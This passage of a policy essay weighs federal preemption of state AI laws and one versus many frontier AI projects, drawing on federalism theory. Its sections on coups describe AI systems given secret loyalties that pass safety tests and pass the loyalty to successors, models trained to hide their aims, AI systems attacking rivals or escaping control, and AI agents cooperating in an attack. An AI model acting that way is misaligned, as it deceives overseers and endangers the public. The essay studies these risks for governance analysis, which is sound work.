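| No rule | None | 15 days | 15 days |

Both kinds of federal law protect residents of the two states with weak rules or none. They differ only for the strict state, but that difference can affect everyone, because under a floor, a developer that prefers one national reporting procedure will follow the strict state's three-day rule everywhere.

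The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
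- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan, register and undergo a yearly audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether they control catastrophic risks well enough.

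Section 9 of the bill as introduced sets a ceiling on state regulation by prohibiting states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists existing California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, though the word "new" might seem to spare them. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for their own purchasing, and authority over companies that use AI.

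On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline that would replace this ceiling with a floor, overriding weaker state laws but keeping more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet published the full text.

Under a federal floor, courts would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but not the audits the federal law requires, a court could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and the two methods might give different answers. Under the ceiling, a court would only have to decide whether a state duty falls within the three forbidden areas, though lawyers could dispute the boundaries of those areas too.

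### The case for one national rule

State rules can impose duties that are hard to meet together. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting the personal information that would let them do so. Schruers added that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses bear the heaviest costs from inconsistent rules.

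This argument is stronger for AI products in general than for frontier models. New York requires frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Large frontier developers can also afford lawyers more easily than a start-up that sells a chatbot can. CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

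The argument that one state would end up governing residents of others is harder to answer. A developer normally trains a model once and offers it throughout the country. If California dictated how to train it, people in Ohio would live with a rule made by officials they can't vote out. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would therefore make rules on how developers design and train models national, while still letting states regulate how people use them. His reasoning resembles Weingast's requirement that a federation preserve a common market.

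Competition between states does little to stop a large state from setting national practice. A developer can move its headquarters out of California and still want to sell to the nearly 40 million people there. Schruers warned that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, but that threat is more believable against a small state, which therefore can't set national practice in the same way.

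But the case for a federal ceiling depends on what the strict state requires. If New York makes a developer report incidents faster, Ohioans bear almost none of the cost and may benefit. If New York bans a training method, Ohioans could lose a product they want. The case for a ceiling is therefore much stronger for rules on how to build a model than for rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are the subjects on which the FRONTIER Act would restrict states.

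### When Washington does not act

A ceiling leaves people dependent on the federal government's willingness to regulate. That worries critics partly because of timing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop.

The bill's timetable supports this objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Once it licensed the first available assessor, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a license the same day, developers might not have to hire an assessor for about 18 months. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their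 federal replacements are ready.

The bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but would be permanent, which ARI also criticized. Fiefia had objected even to a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Federal officials might also become too close to the companies they regulate. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model of capture doesn't determine whether AI companies would find Washington or the states easier to influence. A company that wants weak rules has to win only once if a federal ceiling limits how strict state rules can be, but otherwise it must persuade many legislatures. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Yet one determined state could adopt a bad rule that others must accept, which was Madison's worry about small territories.

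The FRONTIER Act tries to guard against federal neglect by letting state attorneys general enforce federal duties. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how limited this power would be for the section on outside assessors:

1. A state attorney general opts in to receive assessors' reports.
2. If a developer breaks the rules, that official may sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, after notifying the U.S. attorney general where feasible.
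3. If the U.S. attorney general has already sued over the same violations, the state can't bring its own case while the federal one is pending. If the federal suit comes later, the state's case stops.

States could therefore act when federal prosecutors do nothing, but a slow or halfhearted federal case could keep them waiting. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, including suits under state law. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct. This protection may encourage good firms to take the work, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

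### The governors' division

On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association proposed its own division of tasks between Washington and the states. Two Democrats and two Republicans lead the council that wrote the plan. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the federal government would handle national and international risks from AI development, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

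The governors' division follows subsidiarity fairly closely, since a cyberattack by an AI system can cross state lines at once, while schools and police departments already answer to states. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all regulate development, which the governors would leave to Washington. If states stopped regulating development before Congress acted, nobody would regulate it. The governors didn't ask states to stop, and they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

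Obernolte said the same day that Congress could still pass a bipartisan package before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But Democrats won both chambers in the November election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by December 1. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

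### Restraining Washington and restraining companies

The dispute gives qualified support to Madison's idea of double security. The administration spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws without a statute, but the states kept their legal authority, partly because their own officials objected and partly because the Senate refused to take that authority away. Not every state made full use of it, however. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one, and Utah's bill failed.

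The states have restrained AI companies less. California's law requires large developers to write and follow safety plans but sets no standard for how safe their models must be. A $1 million penalty would be 0.02 percent of $5 billion in annual revenue. Disclosure can still help reporters, employees and other governments notice danger, but a developer that reports a risk honestly may remain free to take it.

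The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model if the secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's law gives no state official this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could challenge orders in a federal court in Washington, and Congress would receive a copy of each order.

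A federal floor could combine that emergency power with state laws that remain in force if federal officials neglect their duties. The strictest large state could still set some practices for the whole country. For incident reports and audits, that drawback seems small compared with the benefit of having more than one government able to act.

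## One AI project or many

Washington and the states are fighting over who makes rules for AI companies, but people also disagree about how many organizations should build the most capable AI. Centralized AI development means that a single national or international project builds it, while in multipolar AI several independent actors have advanced AI of comparable capability. Both sides are mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and with the superintelligence that might follow it.

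The number of AI projects doesn't determine who may use the models or who makes the rules. A single project could sell access to everyone, while ten competing projects could all need the same regulator's permission to train a new model.

| Arrangement | Who builds the most capable AI | Who may use it | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed national project | One project | People the government approves | The same government |
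| Open national project | One project | Customers of many competing sellers | The same government |
| Licensed rivals | Several companies | Their customers | A regulator |
| Unregulated rivals | Several companies | Anyone a company accepts | Each company for itself |
| Treaty ban | Nobody | Nobody | The governments that sign |

### Why some people want one project

Supporters of a single project worry that rivals will neglect safety to finish first. Suppose two developers are equally close to a model that is worth 10 to whoever releases it first. Either can get ahead by skipping its safety tests. If the winner skipped them, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 20. The table shows one developer's expected gain or loss.

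| | The rival tests | The rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 5 | −2 |
| The developer skips the tests | 8 | 3 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and each gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get if both ran them. A merged project would have no rival to beat, so it would run the tests. But two separate developers would also run them if each were sure to be fined more than 5 for skipping. The example therefore supports an enforceable common rule as much as a merger.

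Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can giving teams better information about one another's progress. The second result weakens the case for having developers publish their progress, though it matters less if they report only to a regulator.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed the danger of a race by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). If all developers kept such a promise, they would end up with one project. But each would have to judge for itself whether the leader deserved its help, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily decide that the leader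 didn't.

The case for a single AI project goes beyond avoiding a race. Spies and criminals can copy a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. A single project would have only one set of weights to guard and more money to guard it with. It could also pause when tests revealed a danger, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. And it could refuse to help anyone design a biological weapon, while with many developers, a person refused by one could turn to the most permissive.

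Not all proposals for a single project have these aims. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted to beat China, so it was calling for a faster race. It favored government contracts with leading companies, which would not necessarily merge them. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a proposal closer to the safety argument. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They did not address whether governments would agree to this.

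Others would rather no project build superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona urged Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban would remove the need to trust any project, but it would give a great deal of power to the governments that inspect the world's computing centers.

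### Public owners

In 2026, several writers and politicians argued that the public should own the leading developers. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. He reasons that the companies built their models from humanity's collective writing and art, so the public should share the wealth. The government would also get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, and could use them to block harmful decisions. Sanders introduced the bill in June, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. Quartz (2026) reports that any company reaching the bill's revenue threshold later would have to hand over the same share.

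The bill would leave the companies separate, so it isn't a plan for centralized development. But the government would hold half the votes in every large developer, which might stop a race and might also let a president direct the whole industry.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the United States should turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional bodies would run the computing centers, much as they run water and power utilities. Public laboratories would cooperate, so they wouldn't need the competing training runs that now consume so much money and energy. This split between central development and dispersed operation somewhat resembles the Ostroms' distinction between arranging a service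 and producing it, though the essay draws instead on the history of national laboratories and utilities.

Others worry more about danger than waste. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Congress created after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam. Kim also reports proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety.

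The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes every form of public ownership. It draws openly on the competition view, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek and describing markets as a process of discovery. It argues that if officials owned part of the industry, companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and officials could influence what models tell people. The institute notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The example shows that a government can change a company's decisions without owning most of it. The institute fears this kind of influence, which Senator Sanders hopes public ownership would provide. Republicans also disagree about public ownership. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, criticized the Sanders bill, while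 Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes, according to Ma (2026).

### A coup without soldiers

The strongest argument for keeping several developers is that a small group could use the only advanced AI to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators need people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI that could replace them would remove this check, and Forethought identifies three ways in which that could help someone take power:

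- Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey them alone, for example by insisting that military robots follow the head of state's orders.
- Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which behave normally until that person gives an order.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

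A secret loyalty could spread like this:

1. The head of an AI company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him and able to pass safety tests.
3. That generation designs its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army buys robots and drones that run on the company's AI.
5. He orders them to take over the government.

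A single AI project would make it easier to concentrate power. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project, so they might miss a hidden loyalty in its AI systems. Those systems could do the audit themselves, but they might share the loyalty. The project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best models, and the army would have no other supplier.

Buying robots from several suppliers does not by itself prevent a coup. If one of three suppliers secretly keeps control of its robots, it commands a third of the force, and Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. The other suppliers' systems must therefore be able to stop those robots, and must actually do so.

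Nobody has staged a coup this way, and the argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. By then researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought also thinks a serious risk remains with several equally capable companies. More companies mean more executives who might attempt a coup, so the case for having several depends on the companies watching one another, and there is little evidence yet on whether they would.

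### Customers and competitors

Competition also gives developers a reason to sell good models early and cheaply. If ordinary companies, newspapers and foreign governments can buy AI nearly as good as what the developers use themselves, they are harder to exploit. Buyers can also demand proof that these systems have no hidden loyalties, and switch sellers if they don't get it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries.

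Some supporters of multipolar AI object to a single project even if its leaders are kind. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with him at will, as a master can with a slave he treats well. Everyone outside an all-powerful project would be unfree in this sense. Supporters also expect the project's leaders to become worse over time, because people who no longer need anyone's approval hear less criticism and have less reason to behave well.

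Another argument concerns AI that its makers fail to control. AI systems of unrelated design would be less likely to share a flaw, so people could use one to check another. But as with the five centers of authority at the start, having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one is dangerous. A single failure would matter much more here if one rogue system could do irreparable damage.

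### Forethought on a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares one merged Western project with several on racing, power and security.

Merging AI projects would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reason to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

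Merging Western AI projects could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A country with a long lead has time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Suppose the best American developer is 12 months ahead, and pooling Western computing power would save it 6 months. Its lead would then grow to 18 months. But if China responded by merging its own projects and saved 8 months, the American lead would shrink to 10. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. Politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

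Forethought is more confident that merging the projects would concentrate power, because it would remove the rivals with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, and tie the project closely to the US government. A president has limited time, so a single project would probably get more of his attention than any one of several.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defenses, but it would be a more tempting target. In the earlier example of three developers, merging makes theft less likely only if the merged project's risk of theft stays below 27 percent. Forethought thinks merging would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would try harder.

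Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects would be good. Its best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. As safeguards, the government could let many companies adapt the merged project's models and sell access to them, and could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that these safeguards would last. They would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project's leaders could abandon them once those leaders were powerful enough. By contrast, a company with rivals loses its customers if it stops serving them, whatever its leaders prefer.

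This is the problem of self-enforcement again. Forethought uses the constitutional language of checks and balances but relies mostly on competition to make the checks hold. Its reasoning is persuasive about a project that already has overwhelming power. It applies less to the earlier years, when courts, legislators and the project's own staff could still enforce the rules.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how dangerous uncontrolled AI is. Forethought's writers put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Suppose merging would cut that risk by a tenth and add 2 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, merging removes 1 point of risk and adds 2, but if it is 50 percent, merging removes 5 and adds 2. So people who agree about everything else could reach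 opposite conclusions.

Some people favor planning for a single AI project because they think rising training costs make one inevitable. Forethought argues that a second developer can still enter if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. For example, if revenue is 100 and training costs 40, two developers can each take 50 and make a profit, but if training costs 60, only one can.

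More seriously, the leader could use AI to speed up its own research until nobody can catch it. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it was growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate, rivals could always buy a model less than a year behind the leader's. The rule would also put dangerous models in more hands, which supporters of a single project want to avoid.

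### Agreeing on a pace

Developers could also stay separate and slow down together. Proposals to do this multiplied in 2026:

1. In June, Anthropic proposed that the top companies find a coordinated way to pause, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy that treated the balance of power between state and society as one of five main concerns.
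2. In July, more than 1,200 employees of rival developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).
3. In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability. His essay proposed outside evaluators inside each developer, coordination across the industry and then global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).
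4. Later that month, leading developers agreed at the White House to admit outside evaluators, among other obligations, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The accord is voluntary.

In the example of the two developers, an agreement to run safety tests raises each one's result from 3 to 5, but either can get 8 by cheating while the other keeps its word. Evaluators make the agreement more credible because they can see who cheats. If they catch half of all violations, a penalty of more than 6 removes the temptation. Without a penalty, evaluators can only warn the other developer.

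American antitrust law is an obstacle to a coordinated pause, since it generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that such a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Townhall's columnist thinks the White House accord removes any need for an antitrust exemption. That seems doubtful, because letting evaluators in doesn't give rivals permission to slow down together.

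The antitrust worry is reasonable. Brennan and Buchanan feared that governments would form a cartel to tax more, and AI companies allowed to agree on a pace of development could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep newcomers out. A narrow exemption for testing and pauses, with officials present at the meetings, would reduce that danger.

Governments could also control the pace of AI development. Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, warned that one company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one once AI automates AI research. They want auditors inside the companies, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its AI systems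 already did 26 percent of its AI research and development with only general supervision, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. The researchers' plan would leave several companies building AI but give one government control over how fast they all move, so much depends on who can review that government's decisions.

### A partnership of middle powers

An international project need not be the only one in the world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for countries that have talent and money but can't keep up with the United States and China on their own. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Smaller countries must therefore choose between using foreign AI, whose supplier can copy their data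 or cut them off, and avoiding it, which makes their economies and armies fall behind.

A partnership would let countries share the cost of computing. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. Five countries splitting the 2028 cost equally would each pay about $4.1 billion. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But the partnership would still buy most of its chips from American companies, so the US government could hold it back.

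The plan centralizes development among the members but makes the world as a whole more multipolar. Members with different interests would also find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else, whereas a single state faces little resistance at home. This resembles Madison's argument for a large republic. Abecassis and colleagues, however, model the plan on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus rather than on federalism. They also want managers who can act quickly without waiting for every member's consent. That would avoid the paralysis of the Articles of Confederation but leave each member less able to stop a decision it considers dangerous.

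### Federalism for AI systems

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, borrow from federalism more directly than anyone else in this debate. They think lawmakers are wrong to treat advanced AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Some AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see. The article therefore counts such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and doesn't make them persons.

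The four actors hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a "federalized, polycentric governance architecture", derived from both federalism and the separation of powers, in which the actors check one another. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs institutions that can already distribute power.

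The scheme is about who checks whom, so it could apply to one developer or to many. It would probably work better with many, because if a single project built every important AI system, people would have no independently built system for comparison, and the same hidden flaw could affect hospitals, courts and the army at once.

Counting AI systems as a separate actor could also weaken accountability. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues complain that the law doesn't make clear who is responsible when a company lets an AI system make its decisions. A company could then blame the system, so a scheme with four actors would need a rule that the company is still responsible for any harm that results.

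## Where the comparison between federal states and rival AI actors holds and where it fails

States can check a national government, and one another, only under certain conditions. The models and cases from federal countries suggest seven:

- No member is much stronger than the others.
- Members can see when someone breaks the rules.
- They have time to respond.
- They don't all fail at once.
- People can leave.
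- A court applies common rules.
- Abuse by one member stays mostly within its borders.

Whether multipolar AI meets these conditions depends on what counts as a member, which could be a country, a developer or an AI system. If one American company runs 10,000 copies of a model, those copies count as 10,000 members if members are AI systems, but as only one if members are developers or countries. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of member.

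| Condition | Countries | Developers in one country | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable strength | Poor | Fairly good among the leaders | Depends on who supplies computing power |
| Visible breaches | Partial | Good only with inspectors | Poor if a system can hide its aims |
| Time to respond | Depends on the length of the lead | Depends on the length of the lead | Possibly very short |
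| Independent failures | Fairly good | Partial | Poor among copies of one model |
| Exit | Costly for most people | Easy for customers | Possible while people can switch systems off |
| Court with common rules | None that every country must obey | Yes | Only through their owners |
| Containment | Poor for the worst dangers | Poor for the worst dangers | Poor for the worst dangers |

Countries competing over AI have no government above them, so they resemble members of a loose league more than states in a federation. American AI developers are subject to a government with courts and an army, but no constitution guarantees them a share of its authority.

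### How evenly matched the rivals are

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a federation's members should be roughly equal in strength, because a member that could match many others combined would insist on ruling them. The German Empire of 1871 came close to what he feared. Prussia had about three fifths of its population, and Prussia's king was automatically emperor.

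Countries are even less equal in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about three times as much AI computing capacity as all other countries combined. But countries also have other kinds of strength. China's nuclear weapons deter an attack regardless of its share of the world's chips, unless AI makes it possible to disable them.

The leading developers are closer to one another. During 2025, models from xAI, Google and OpenAI each took first place on LMArena, a public ranking in which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. That October, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, and a developer may keep a stronger one for itself.

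### Whether a rival has time to defend itself

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, have modeled when a head start is long enough to eliminate a rival. They call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". Their simplest model has two AI systems that both seek power, and the leader attacks as soon as it can. The attack permanently disables the rival if

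attack time < lag + defense time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack, defense time is how long the rival needs to protect itself, and the lag is how far the rival's development trails the leader's. Each system also needs time to become capable of acting, but the model assumes this time is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the result.

If the leader needs 30 days to attack and the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. With a lag of 60 days, it would be ready on day 63, 33 days too late.

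Nobody knows these times precisely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed. In the table, the assumed averages are 15 days for the lag and 3 days for the defense, with standard deviations of 3 days for the lag and the attack and 1 day for the defense. The top row is one of their examples, and the other rows apply the same formula to faster attacks.

| Average attack time | Chance that the attack succeeds |
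|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3% |
| 20 days | 32% |
| 15 days | 75% |
| 10 days | 97% |

Faster attacks can therefore make a harmless lead decisive even if the lead doesn't grow. A company that trails by three months is a close competitor in business, but in this model it would have no chance against an attack that took ten days. The comparison is loose, because the three-month figure measures a gap in test scores between ordinary models, and nobody has shown that an AI system could carry out such an attack.

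A leading system that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving its rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 0. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If others barely punish failure, so that a failed attack is worth 50, a chance above 20 percent is enough. More rivals also make an attack less attractive, since the attacker must defeat all of them to rule alone. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself before preparing an attack, because a stronger system may strike during the preparations.

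Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AI systems less certain about their rivals' capabilities. This can be reconciled with Weingast's coordination game, in which states protect themselves by seeing clearly what the center has done, because rivals can know that someone has broken a rule without knowing exactly how strong everyone is. A good monitoring system would reveal violations but keep secret how the rivals rank in capability.

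The model leaves out bargaining, which federal governments do constantly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a leading actor couldn't make a believable promise of peace, because it would still gain by attacking later. Courts and repeated dealings make such promises more believable in a federation. The model is therefore most relevant to rivals that lack them, such as countries or AI systems that have escaped human control.

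### When all the centers fail together

In the earlier example, each of the five centers had an independent 0.1 chance of abusing its power. Now suppose there is a 0.05 chance of a common fault that makes all five fail at once, such as a flaw in a training method they all use. In the last column of the table, each center's total risk is still 0.1, and only the correlation between their failures is different.

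| | One center | Five independent centers | Five centers with a common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Most fail | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| All fail | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |

The chance that all five fail rises from 0.00001 to about 0.05. Having five centers instead of one now only halves the risk of total failure, and a hundred centers would not lower it further if they all had the same fault.

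AI developers could share many of the same faults because they train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match only a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

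Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Strong models answer the easy ones correctly, so the ones they still get wrong are misleading or have an incorrect official answer. But shared errors are a problem for oversight whatever their cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

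Models that make the same mistakes on a test don't necessarily share a hidden loyalty. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, suggests that developing models separately gives some protection against shared loyalties. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait if both models came from the same base model, but generally not if they came from different ones.

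Copies of one model are therefore poor checks on one another. AI systems can also fail together by cooperating, as many AI agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for preferring several superintelligences to one also depends on the systems being independent. They imagine that each has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. With twenty independent systems, the chance that at least one would side with people rises to 88 percent. But if all twenty developers use the same training method, and it either works or doesn't, twenty systems would be barely safer than one, because they might all share human values or all lack them.

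### When one failure reaches everyone

A governor who jails his critics leaves people in the next state free, but the worst AI failures could cross every border. If one developer's model helps someone spread a contagious disease, customers who left that developer for a more careful one can still catch it, and so can people who never used AI at all.

Which row of the table matters most depends on whether a failure can be contained. For preventing a seizure of power, the most important row is the chance that most or all centers fail, which is lower with five centers. If a single failure can harm everyone, the most important row is the chance that at least one center fails, which is lower with one center. A common fault reduces that chance for five centers from 0.41 to 0.28, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. Common faults therefore reduce both the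 protection that several developers provide against a seizure of power and the risk that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war among superintelligences could kill many bystanders, even if some of the superintelligences protect people. They still tentatively prefer several superintelligences, but someone who thinks such a war is likely could reasonably prefer just one.

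Federations have also dealt with harms that cross borders, such as air pollution and epidemics, usually through some common rules. By the same reasoning, countries with several AI developers need a common minimum safety standard for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Developers can restrain a government only if they can refuse it something. A dispute in 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, tested whether a company could do so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the early history:

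1. In fall 2025, the department demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
2. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
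3. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
4. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, and on March 9 the company challenged them in two courts.

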